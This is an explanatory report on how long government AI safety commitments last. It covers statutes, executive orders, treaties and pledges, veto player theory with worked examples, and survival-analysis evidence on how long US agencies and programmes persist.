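# How long AI safety commitments last under electoral turnover and under entrenched rule

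## What an AI safety commitment is and how it comes undone

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including misuse, accidents and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments pursue it partly through commitments, which are stated obligations meant to bind future conduct. A commitment can be a law, an order, an institution or a promise to other states. Examples include a law that makes developers report dangerous incidents and a declaration in which governments agree to study AI risks together. The politicians who make commitments often leave office while the risks remain, so whether the commitments last depends a good deal on their successors.

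Durability is how long a commitment stays in force and officials apply it. A reversal is the deliberate repeal or replacement of a commitment, or a deliberate refusal to apply it. Researchers measure durability with the hazard rate, the chance that a policy still in force ends in a given year.

### Seven forms, and who can undo each

| Form | Who can undo it | By what act |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's signature | A new law |
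| Agency regulation | The agency, the legislature above it, or a court | A new rule, a new law, or a judgment |
| Executive order | Whoever holds the office | A new order |
| Public institute | The minister or legislature that funds it | A budget cut, a new remit, or closure |
| Treaty | Each party, for itself | Written notice of withdrawal |
| Political declaration | Each signatory, for itself | No formal act; the government stops acting on it |
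| Company pledge to a government | The company | A change to its own policy |

California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, places safety duties on the largest AI developers. Removing it would take a repeal passed by the state legislature and signed by the governor, a court ruling against it, or an act of Congress overriding state AI laws. Congress has not passed such an act so far.

Agencies write detailed rules under powers that a legislature has given them, and can rewrite those rules without a new law. According to the Council of the EU's June 2026 press release *Artificial Intelligence*, changes to the EU's AI Act give the European Commission the power to add AI safety requirements to the rules on machinery. Agencies can also issue direct orders, which are even quicker to impose and just as quick to lift. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*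 (2026) describes an order of 12 June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models.

A president can issue or revoke an executive order with a single signature. Before the 2024 US election, the think tank Brookings warned that American AI policy was "particularly vulnerable to change" because Congress had passed no comprehensive law and the White House had relied on executive action. The next president revoked the 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. A public institute can change course even more easily. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute without needing a vote in Parliament.

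Treaties can be easy to leave. The main one on AI is a convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Any party can withdraw by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, and the withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. An amendment enters into force only after every party has accepted it, so a government that dislikes one clause will find it simpler to quit than to renegotiate. The convention also needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it binds anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, the EU's, from May 2026. The United States and Britain have signed but not ratified,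 so neither has any treaty duties to withdraw from yet.

Declarations and company pledges have no legal force. Companies made safety pledges to the White House in July 2023. In November 2023, 29 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a shared agenda on AI risk, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a follow-up summit in Seoul, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Companies put their detailed promises in policies they write themselves. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that some outside observers read as a weakening, nobody outside the company had the power to object or demand a justification, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out.

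*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) compares AI policies from American states, the US federal government, the EU and Canada, and concludes that the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts. In its account, executive protections can be created and removed quickly, while statutes take longer to pass but last longer. Some of its own cases don't fit this pattern neatly. An executive requirement that US agencies keep inventories of their AI systems has been in place since December 2020 and has outlasted two changes of president, while Colorado's legislature replaced its AI statute in May 2026, two years after passing it. The form of an instrument determines how much work it takes to reverse, but a reversal also requires someone who wants it.

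### How commitments end

The simplest way for a commitment to end is repeal, when the body with the power to cancel it does so without replacing it. A new rule can also replace a commitment, and it may be stronger, weaker or a mixture. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a mixed case. A 2024 White House memorandum required federal agencies to tell people when AI was involved in decisions about them, and to offer them an opt-out, human review and a way to appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the appeals, human oversight and AI inventories but dropped the notice and the opt-out. Without notice, people may never learn that AI was involved, which makes the appeals hard to use.

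Hollowing out a commitment means keeping it on paper while removing its money, staff, enforcement or purpose. In an invented country, parliament requires developers to submit every large AI model to a national testing office. If the office has not opened a review within 60 days, the developer may release the model. Each review takes two years of one person's work, so the office's 40 staff can review 20 models a year, enough for the 18 that companies submit. Then a new government takes office and decides that the reviews slow the industry down. It leaves the law unchanged but freezes hiring and lets staff leave for better-paid jobs until six remain. Those six can review three models a year, and developers release the other 15 untested when the 60 days run out.

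Hollowing out is difficult to measure in real governments. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements in the United States. True compliance may be higher, since an agency could have complied without publishing the fact. The figure also does not separate requirements that agencies never carried out from those they carried out and later abandoned.

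Deferral keeps a commitment but moves its start date. The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Five weeks before that date, the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, gave final approval to delaying them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. The regulation that delayed the rules also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A delay can give regulators time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to seek further changes.

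Some commitments lapse before they become law. A government announces a bill, companies and other states plan around it, and the parliamentary session closes before the bill passes. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed this way in January 2025, without any legislator having to vote against it. The main remaining Canadian protection for people affected by government AI is a directive that the executive can amend by itself.

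Drift happens without anyone deciding to change the rule. The rule stays the same while the technology it governs changes, so it does less than its makers intended. SB 53 is a current example. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of its duties apply only where a developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue and the model's training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. In 2025 outside analysts estimated that a few models exceeded this threshold, and the drafters evidently expected the most dangerous systems to be among them.

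By December 2026 that expectation looked doubtful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. According to a clarification that the forum user backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform*, this total includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the count in the California law. The law may still cover some larger Claude models, and the statement concerns only one company. Even so, capable models now fall below the law's threshold, although legislators have not amended the statute.

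California's lawmakers foresaw that their AI safety law would need updating, but chose a weak way to do it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend updates every year. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the law by regulation, but an analysis for the California Assembly lists that power among the provisions removed to meet opponents' concerns. The department can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature has to vote for it.

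### Leaders, parties and regimes

Electoral turnover is the replacement of a governing party or leader through an election. Entrenched rule is rule by a leader or party that elections cannot realistically remove. Because many entrenched rulers hold elections, Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *How Dictatorships Work* counts a dictatorship as ended by election only when someone from outside the ruling camp wins a competitive vote and takes office. By that test Ghana became a democracy in 2000, although many scholars date the change to 1992, the year of its first multiparty election.

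Entrenched regimes differ in who can restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, one leader controls policy and appointments, and no elite body can restrain that leader. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, adds that neither the party, if there is one, nor the security forces have independent control. In a party-based regime, the ruling party's own bodies shape policy, appointments and succession. Gehlbach and Yu contrast Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party with the personalist dictatorships of Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Real governments fall between the two types, and a party-based regime can become more personalist over time.

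A change of leader, a change of party and a change of regime are separate events, and a commitment may survive one but not another. A governing party can replace its prime minister between elections and keep its programme. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, for choosing leaders and policies. Egypt's regime continued after assassins killed President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and a clerical regime with different rules and elites took over. A regime can also change while the leader stays. Venezuela's Hugo Chávez won office in a fair election, but Geddes and colleagues judge that his government made the system authoritarian between 2002 and 2005 by harassing opponents and interfering with the media.

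When a dictator falls, the regime often survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy. Personalist regimes, in which one person rules, are the exception. Their leaders and the regimes themselves fall at similar yearly rates, so the ruler's policies usually end when the ruler leaves power.

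Leadership changes also differ in whether the new leader relies on the same supporting coalition as the old one, meaning the groups that keep a leader in power. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura 2016) presents a dataset that records which leadership changes brought in someone with a different supporting coalition. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008 (McCaig 2016, *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition*). Researchers can use it to study whether policy follows the person in office or the groups behind that person.

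### Lasting and deserving to last

Whether a commitment lasts is a different question from whether it should, and people who care about AI safety easily confuse the two. Gaikwad and colleagues quote an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report: governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. AI moves so fast that some early rules will turn out to be wrong, and undoing them will be an improvement. Lock-in is when a policy persists after most of the people it affects would favour changing it, or after the evidence supports changing it. A small example would be a training threshold that misses dangerous models but that nobody can get the votes to change.

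A good safeguard may not keep protecting people after a change of government, and its durability can even do harm. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) presents a formal model of governments that use AI to make administrative decisions. First, a government sets legal safeguards. Agencies then adopt AI together with standard checks that pass or flag each decision. Finally, a successor inherits this system, and with some probability that successor is an autocrat who wants to abuse it without being caught. Stable, well-documented checks deter open violations, but they also let insiders learn exactly what passes, so an official who wants to turn an agency against political opponents can revise each case until it clears review. Peterson finds that once open violations are rare, making the checks more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger. This is a theoretical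 result with no data behind it, and Peterson does not recommend giving up audits.

Elections regularly bring in people who may want to undo what their predecessors did, and some of them have campaigned on doing so. A ruler who expects to stay for decades has no such successor to worry about, and could in principle keep a promise for as long as an AI system takes to develop, or longer. But there may be nobody who can hold that ruler to the promise. Geddes and colleagues observe that dictatorships lack third-party enforcement of formal political rules, so no independent court or legislature can make the leadership obey them. In a democracy, a commitment is most at risk around elections, whose timing is roughly known, whereas a ruler whom nobody can restrain can end one whenever the ruler's interests change.

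## Veto players and the power to change a rule

A new government that dislikes a commitment usually cannot undo it alone. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory of policy change on that fact in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). Scholars had tended to compare countries one feature at a time, such as whether they had a presidential or parliamentary system, or two parties or many. Tsebelis proposed comparing all countries by whose agreement is needed to change a policy.

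### Players, defaults and the winset

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, counts them in three steps. He starts with the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, such as a president or a chamber of parliament. Where a stable majority controls a chamber, he replaces the chamber with the parties in that majority, since each can withhold its votes. Then he drops any player whose wishes fall between those of the others, because that player adds no new obstacle.

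The status quo is the policy in force, and it continues if the veto players fail to agree. A law with no end date therefore stays in force during a deadlock. A programme that needs new money every year may lose its funding, depending on which rule applies when no budget passes. Under the rule Tsebelis uses as an example, last year's amounts carry over, so the programme continues.

The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If it is empty, nothing can change, and if it is large, many different changes could pass. Tsebelis treats its size as a rough measure of a political system's capacity for change. To find the winset, he assumes that each player has one ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it.

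The winset contains every option that could pass. Which one does pass depends on who sets the agenda, meaning who makes the proposal that the others can only accept or refuse. If the agenda setter knows what the others want, it proposes the option in the winset that it likes best. In a parliamentary system the government usually sets the agenda. In a presidential system the legislature does, because it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it.

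Tsebelis predicts that policy will be more stable when there are more veto players, when their policy positions are further apart, and when bodies such as parliaments need more than a simple majority to decide.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has a law on testing AI models, and its strictness is measured from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the strictest rule anyone proposes). The law stands at 7. Three players must agree to any change, and their ideal levels are 3, 5 and 2. Each accepts only a change that brings the law closer to its ideal.

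The player at 5 is two points away from the current law, so it will accept anything within two points of 5, which means 3 to 7. In general, a player with ideal *x* facing a status quo *q* accepts everything between *q* and 2*x* − *q*. For the players at 3 and 2 that range runs from 7 down past the bottom of the scale, so either would accept abolition. All three agree only on 3 to 7. They can weaken the law but cannot abolish it, and the player at 5 is the only one stopping them. (At exactly 3 this player is no better off than before. The usual convention is that an indifferent player gives way.)

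The result depends on who sets the agenda. If the player at 5 does, it proposes 5 and the others accept. If either of the others does, the law falls to 3.

| Law now | Players' ideals | Changes all would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3, 5, 2 | 3 to 7 | Falls to 5 or 3, depending on who proposes |
| 7 | 3, 8, 2 | None | Stays at 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 to 7 | Falls to 2 |
| 1 | 0, 5, 8 | None | Stays at 1 |

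Now an election replaces the player at 5 with one at 8. The newcomer accepts only a stricter law, between 7 and 9, while the other two accept only a weaker one. The law cannot change, although two of the three players want a much weaker one. If the player at 2 could act alone, it would move the law to 2.

In the last row, this kind of protection keeps a very weak law in place. The law is at 1, and two of the three players want a much stricter one. Without the player at 0, they would raise it to 5 or 8, but that player accepts nothing above 1. Tsebelis points out that whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo.

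On a single scale, nobody can weaken a law while at least one veto player wants it at least as strict as it is, and nobody can strengthen it while at least one wants it no stricter. Any law between the players' lowest and highest ideals therefore stays where it is. With players at 2, 3 and 5, laws from 2 to 5 stay in place, and with players at 2, 3 and 8, laws from 2 to 8 do. The size of this range depends on the distance between the extremes. The player at 3 makes no difference in either case, and neither would a hundred more players between the extremes. Tsebelis calls such players "absorbed".

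A weakened law can therefore become safe from further cuts. Once the players at 2, 3 and 5 have cut the law from 7 to 5, it lies within the range of their preferences, so they cannot agree to cut it again. A further cut would need new players, or existing ones who have changed their minds.

Real laws differ in more than strictness, so the frozen cases are less certain. The player at 8 might accept weaker testing in return for tougher reporting of incidents. Tsebelis rules out such trades and assumes that players give every issue equal weight. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that without these assumptions even many veto players might agree easily if they cared about different issues.

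Many veto players are groups. A chamber that decides by simple majority behaves roughly like one person near the centre of its members' views, but with some slack, because different majorities can form on different proposals. Tsebelis uses this slack to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes later passed. A higher voting threshold reduces the slack and can remove it, while a lower one increases it. Until 1987, European Community governments in practice decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. After they moved to qualified majority voting, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

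### Four kinds of government

In a parliamentary system where one party holds a majority, that party is the only veto player. Tsebelis puts Britain in this group. The House of Lords can only delay most bills, although a delay that lasts until an election has sometimes killed one. If a new governing party wants the testing law at 2, it can move the law to 2. Tsebelis adds that such a party gains little from writing detailed procedures into law to bind its successors, who can easily write new ones.

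A coalition has a veto player for each party whose votes it needs. A Danish party leader, quoted in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, said of one such government, "We could stop everything we did not like." A law can therefore survive a change of government. Suppose a party at 8 governed with a party at 6, and after the election it governs with a party at 2. The new member wants to gut the testing law, but the law stays at 7 because the party at 8 is still in the cabinet. The law becomes vulnerable when every party that wants it that strict has left office. An upper house can add another veto player. Tsebelis counts two or three veto players in Germany, depending on whether the same majority controls both chambers.

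The House, the Senate and the president are the three institutional veto players for a federal law in the United States. Two-thirds of each chamber can override the president's veto. The Senate allows a minority to block most bills by refusing to end debate, and under the rule Tsebelis described in 2000, ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. The pivotal senator on an ordinary bill is therefore the one who would cast the sixtieth vote to end debate.

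If the president is at 2, the House majority at 3 and that senator at 8, a testing law at 7 survives, as in the second row of the table. But if the same requirement rests on an executive order, it falls to 2 even though the politicians' positions are the same, because only the president has to agree.

Politicians consider who can veto a measure when they choose a procedure for passing it. In France, a parliamentary majority hostile to President François Mitterrand tried to act through government ordinances, which needed his signature. He refused to sign, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

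In a personalist regime the leader is the only veto player and, like a British majority government, can change the law to match their own preferences at any time. In Britain those preferences can change when the governing party loses an election to a rival with other views, whereas a personalist ruler stays in power but may change their mind. The theory is harder to apply to personalist regimes because they often have assemblies and courts that hold veto powers on paper. An assembly that has never been able to refuse the leader anything is not a veto player, whatever powers the constitution gives it.

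### Power to change and reasons to change

A ruler who is the only veto player can change a law at any time, but may have no reason to. If the law already matches the ruler's ideal, it can last as long as the ruler does. If it differs only slightly, the improvement may not be worth the trouble of drafting a new law. Tsebelis is explicit that veto players slow change down or let it through, but do not produce any particular policy. A forecast therefore also needs the players' preferences and the position of the status quo. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, which applies his approach to 94 democracies, similarly argues that easy amendment rules are necessary but not sufficient for significant constitutional amendments.

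The number of veto players is a poor guide to how long a commitment will last, but it still matters to anyone who has to rely on the commitment. A company deciding whether to build a testing laboratory, or a foreign government deciding whether to match a promise, cannot know what a ruler will want in five years, but it can tell when nobody could stop the ruler from breaking the promise. A promise from a single veto player may therefore attract less trust than a promise from three, even if it lasts just as long.

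Having several veto players protects the text of a law better than its application. Tsebelis argues that courts and officials have more freedom to interpret a law when the legislature cannot agree to correct them. Suppose the testing law stands at 7 on the scale, but an agency enforces it as though it stood at 4. The players at 2 and 3 will not vote to restore it, and the player at 8 cannot restore it alone. A law can be hollowed out in this way while every player still has its veto. Tsebelis's main evidence concerns courts. While European governments needed unanimity, the European Court of Justice took many of the decisions that moved integration forward, and its role shrank once qualified majority voting let governments overrule it more easily. The theory is less settled on officials. Lawmakers who foresee the problem may write detailed procedures to limit an agency's discretion, and how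 far they succeed depends on how much they agree among themselves.

### Testing the theory on real laws

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis's best-known test of his theory, covers laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. It found that governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer significant laws, while governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors produced more.

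Ganghof thinks this evidence is thin. The most divided government produced on average only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The relationship is no longer statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and Britain. Three of the four were in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) later tested the theory on about 5,600 reform measures from 13 West European countries between roughly 1985 and 2005. Tsebelis had only 75 significant laws to work with. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, checked them against reports by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and recorded each concrete change in social, labour, economic or tax policy. They counted a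 new five-day waiting period for unemployment benefit, for example, but not a vague statement that a government had begun to fight unemployment. The average was just under 18 measures per country per year.

They then measured how far apart the governing parties stood on a left-right scale based on election manifestos. Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. The result did not support the pure form of the theory, which treats every governing party as a veto player.

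The results differed by type of government. In "minimal winning" cabinets, every party has a veto because the cabinet would lose its majority if any party left. As the parties in these cabinets went from closest together to furthest apart, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14. Other cabinets showed no such pattern. A minority government depends on opposition parties, which the simple count leaves out, while an oversized coalition includes at least one party that the others could outvote. Ganghof had raised both difficulties years earlier, and there were signs of the same split in Tsebelis's labour-law data.

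Changes of government had a separate effect. Governments introduced more reforms the further they stood from the average position of governments in the previous four years, from about 18 a year at the smallest distance to 25 at the largest. They also passed about a fifth fewer measures in election years, and more when they had longer left in their term. This suggests that a commitment a new government dislikes is most at risk early in the term. But the count includes reforms of every kind, so a measure that extended a predecessor's policy counted the same as one that undid it. None of the four policy areas was technology or safety.

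Evidence from the United States does not fit the theory well. If disagreement among veto players blocks change, Congress should pass fewer important laws when one party holds the presidency and the other controls a chamber. David Mayhew found no significant difference between divided and unified government. Tsebelis replies that the Senate's 60-vote rule forces the parties to cooperate even under unified government, so the two situations are more alike than they look. That is plausible, but evidence from the states also conflicts with the theory. *Divided we reform?*, a study of welfare policy in US states from 1978 to 2010, found that states were around 25 percent more likely to adopt a reform under divided government. Its case studies suggest that the governor and the two chambers competed over policy, each wanting its own reform. Veto players who compete for credit may therefore change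 policy more often than a single player without a rival.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (2010) goes further and disputes that a country with many veto players must be slow to adapt.

### When an extra veto player speeds reform up

Gehlbach and Malesky (2007), in *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform*, explain one way an additional veto player can produce a larger change, depending on who sets the agenda. If a testing law starts at 1 on a policy scale, a single player who prefers 3 will move it to 3. If there is also a second veto player who prefers 7 and has the right to make proposals, the law will move from 1 to 5, because the first player will accept anything up to 5. Reversal also becomes harder, because 5 lies between the two players' preferences and neither can move the law without the other's consent.

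This works only if all the players want to move in the same direction and the newcomer wants more change and controls the agenda. Gehlbach and Malesky looked for it in 24 countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where most politicians in the early 1990s agreed on leaving state socialism but disagreed about how far to go. They used the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's yearly scores for economic reform, rescaled so that 0 meant an unreformed socialist economy and 100 meant the end of the transition.

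At low levels of reform, having more veto players was associated with faster change. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of veto players was associated with about two extra points of change a year, compared with an average of 3.8. Once the reform score reached somewhere between 43 and 51, having more veto players was associated with slower change. This reversal came at a higher score for reforms that most politicians supported, such as freeing trade, than for contested ones, such as restructuring state companies. The pattern was unclear in three of the eight reform areas.

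The test is limited as evidence about durability because Gehlbach and Malesky measured the size of each year's change but not its direction. A country that undid a reform scored the same as one that reformed further. Slower change in the reformed countries is consistent with veto players protecting reforms, but it would also appear if those countries had run out of easy reforms, although Gehlbach and Malesky adjust for how far each country had already gone. The published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), offers a different mechanism, in which extra veto players weaken special interests that prefer inefficient reforms. It also shows formally that reversals become less likely as the number of veto players rises.

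Research on inflation offers more direct evidence of persistence. Tsebelis cites Daniel Treisman's comparison of 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that federal countries tended to keep their existing inflation patterns. Inflation stayed low in rich federal countries and high in developing ones. This suggests that veto players preserve existing policy, whether good or bad, rather than consistently improving or worsening it.

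In the worked example, too, neither the law at 7 nor the law at 1 changed, because the players disagreed about which way to move each one.

### Ganghof's objections, and vetoes that do not last

Ganghof accepts as common sense that people with a veto will use it, but he doubts that researchers can apply veto player theory without adjusting it to fit the case. They have to decide who the veto players are, what each one wants, and whether all of them are alike enough to count equally. With enough freedom in these choices, a researcher can explain almost anything. For example, when a British government with no other veto player to satisfy made large concessions on pension reform, one scholar preserved the theory by splitting the British executive into several players.

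Preferences are the hardest to determine, because they can change just when they matter. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and one study found that those with several veto players cut less. Left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich, yet they cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's government did in Britain. Ganghof argues that this was probably because finance ministers came to believe high rates no longer worked once other countries had lowered theirs. If one politician's beliefs changed for that reason, those of the other veto players probably did too, and the number of veto players then stopped mattering. A serious AI accident could likewise change every veto player's preferences at once and make earlier estimates of how hard a rule is to change useless.

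Ganghof also questions the assumption that a player accepts any improvement, however small. Suppose a minority government whose ideal policy is 3 needs the support of an opposition party whose ideal is 5 to change a law now at 7. On Tsebelis's assumptions, the party lets the law move to 3. But helping a rival look effective may lose the party votes, so it may want more in return. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the furthest from its ideal that a player will let the policy end up, divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. Tsebelis's players have a ratio of 1. If the opposition party's ratio is one half, it accepts a distance of one point instead of two, and the law moves only to 4.

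A small coalition party that badly wants to stay in office may have a ratio above 1. A junior partner at 8 with a ratio of 1.5 would let the law slip from 7 to 6.5, against its own policy wishes. The simple calculation therefore overstates the safety of a law that depends on such a partner.

Some vetoes are more likely to be used than others. An opposition party that controls an upper house may gain from making the government fail. Small parties have held the balance of power in the Australian Senate for most of the time since 1962, but they have almost no chance of governing. They gain little from obstruction and risk a reputation for it, so they mostly revise bills instead of blocking them. Tsebelis expects judges appointed by the governing parties to share those parties' views and so add no obstacle. But in German tax policy, the Constitutional Court became an important veto player against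 politicians who shared the judges' belief in taxing different kinds of income equally but also had budgets and elections to consider.

Because of these problems, Ganghof doubts that tests like Tsebelis's could ever have refuted the theory. If the labour-law study had not supported it, researchers would probably have blamed the crude measures of party preferences. Ganghof suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before it yields testable claims. The 2017 study of 5,600 reforms partly supports this view, since the theory worked only after the researchers had specified which parties actually held a veto.

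Vetoes can also be abolished. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, studied 21 established democracies from 1955 to 2015 and found eight legislative bodies with an absolute or nearly absolute veto over ordinary laws. They scored each on how tightly it constrained governments, using features such as whether it could dismiss the cabinet, whether it could be dissolved and whether its members voted on party lines. Six scored as restrictive, and three of those lost their veto. Sweden abolished its upper house in 1970, Finland ended the power of one-third of its parliament to delay a bill until after the next election in 1987, and Belgium removed its Senate's absolute veto in 1995. The two permissive bodies, the upper houses of Germany and Australia, kept theirs.

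Ganghof and Eppner conclude that a veto which constrains governments too tightly encourages them to remove it. Formal protection may not prevent this. Finland's constitution was fairly hard to amend, but eventually every player whose consent was needed to remove the veto wanted it gone. The same reasoning would apply to an AI safety office with the power to block any model release. If it blocked releases often and governments had no way around it, successive governments would share a reason to abolish it.

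Eight cases give that conclusion only limited support. Belgium weakened its Senate as part of becoming a federation, and there is little sign that the Senate had been obstructive. The restrictive chambers in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands survived. Ganghof and Eppner's explanation is that the same parties usually controlled both houses, so the veto seldom caused trouble. In Italy that had begun to change, and the government was trying to weaken the Senate when they wrote. Italian voters rejected the plan in a referendum that December.

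## How long laws, programmes and executive orders last

A forecaster who knows the veto players can tell whether a later government could undo a commitment, but not how often governments do so. To find that out, political scientists have followed large numbers of agencies, laws and orders and recorded when each one ended. Almost all of this research covers the United States, and none of it covers AI rules, most of which are less than four years old. It still gives a rough idea of the odds. It also suggests that many policies last mainly because politicians lose interest in them or because their effects are too hard to undo, rather than because of vetoes.

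### Working with hazard rates

Political scientists study how long policies last using survival analysis, the method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness and whether a treatment helps. They treat repeal or abolition as the equivalent of death and estimate the hazard rate, which is the rate at which surviving policies end.

Suppose a group of 1,000 laws has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year. Ten laws end in the first year, leaving 990, and 1 percent of those end in the second year, leaving about 980. Each year multiplies the number of surviving laws by 0.99, so the share left after 20 years is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 percent. This is a little above 80 percent because each year's 1 percent is taken from a smaller group.

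| Yearly hazard rate | In force after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 12% | Almost none |

A law with a 5 percent annual hazard rate will probably last through one four-year presidential term, but it has only about a one in three chance of lasting through five terms.

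Some policies are still in force when a study ends, so researchers don't know how long they will last. If a study ends in 2012, for example, researchers know only that a law from 2005 has lasted seven years so far. Leaving such laws out would make laws look shorter-lived than they are, because the sample would contain only laws that had already ended. Survival analysis instead counts the 2005 law among the laws at risk of ending for the seven years researchers observed it, then drops it from the calculation.

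### Agencies and programmes

For years many scholars believed that government agencies almost never die. The best-known evidence came from Herbert Kaufman, who in 1976 compared the US agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) argued that Kaufman's sample was biased towards agencies that last. Kaufman counted agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that opened and closed between those years, such as one that ran from 1935 to 1945. Any agency he included because it existed in 1973 had necessarily survived until then. He also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones.

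Lewis used the US government's official manual, which lists abolished agencies in an appendix, to track 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended (Lewis's own text gives 62 percent). Those 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years give an average hazard rate of just under 4 percent a year. At that rate, fewer than half of all agencies would last 20 years.

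An agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. This rule can overstate how much policy disappears. It can also miss agencies that have been weakened, because an agency that changes only its name counts as surviving. Britain's AI Safety Institute would probably count as surviving when it became the AI Security Institute, whatever happened to its priorities.

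Elections had a large effect on how long agencies survived. An agency's hazard rate rose by about 67 percent when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. An increase of that size would raise an annual rate of 1 percent to 1.67 percent and cut the share of agencies surviving 20 years from 82 percent to 71 percent. The hazard rate was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency. The risk was greatest when one party had held both at an agency's creation and the other party later did, which made the agency about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years. A change of majority in the House of Representatives made no clear difference by itself.

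These results fit veto player theory, since an agency under divided government is more likely to have a defender with a veto. Agencies created by statute were also about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, although Kaufman had found no difference. But politicians may choose statutes for the agencies that already have the widest support, so the statute itself may explain only part of the gap.

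Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes that the US government established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. A programme is a smaller unit than an agency, which may run dozens of them. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1 percent chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5 percent chance of being either terminated or changed. If those rates held steady, about 90 percent of programmes would still exist after ten years, but only around 63 percent would be unchanged.

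Programmes became less likely to end after about ten years. Berry and Howell think this is partly because interest groups and officials have by then had time to organise in a programme's defence. It may also be because weak programmes end early and leave the strong ones behind. Imagine 100 programmes, of which 50 always have a 10 percent chance of ending each year and the other 50 never end. In the first year five programmes end, or 5 percent of the group. After ten years about 67 remain, of which 17 are the weak kind, so the group's annual rate has fallen to about 2.6 percent even though no individual programme has become less likely to end.

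A government that keeps a weak AI testing programme alive for ten years has made it stronger if age itself protects programmes, but has only postponed its end if older programmes last longer just because weak ones die first. Earlier work on agencies does not settle which is true. Daniel Carpenter, using the agencies in Kaufman's 1923 list, found that their risk of termination neither rose nor fell steadily with age. Lewis could not establish a clear pattern either, and chose a statistical model that does not require one.

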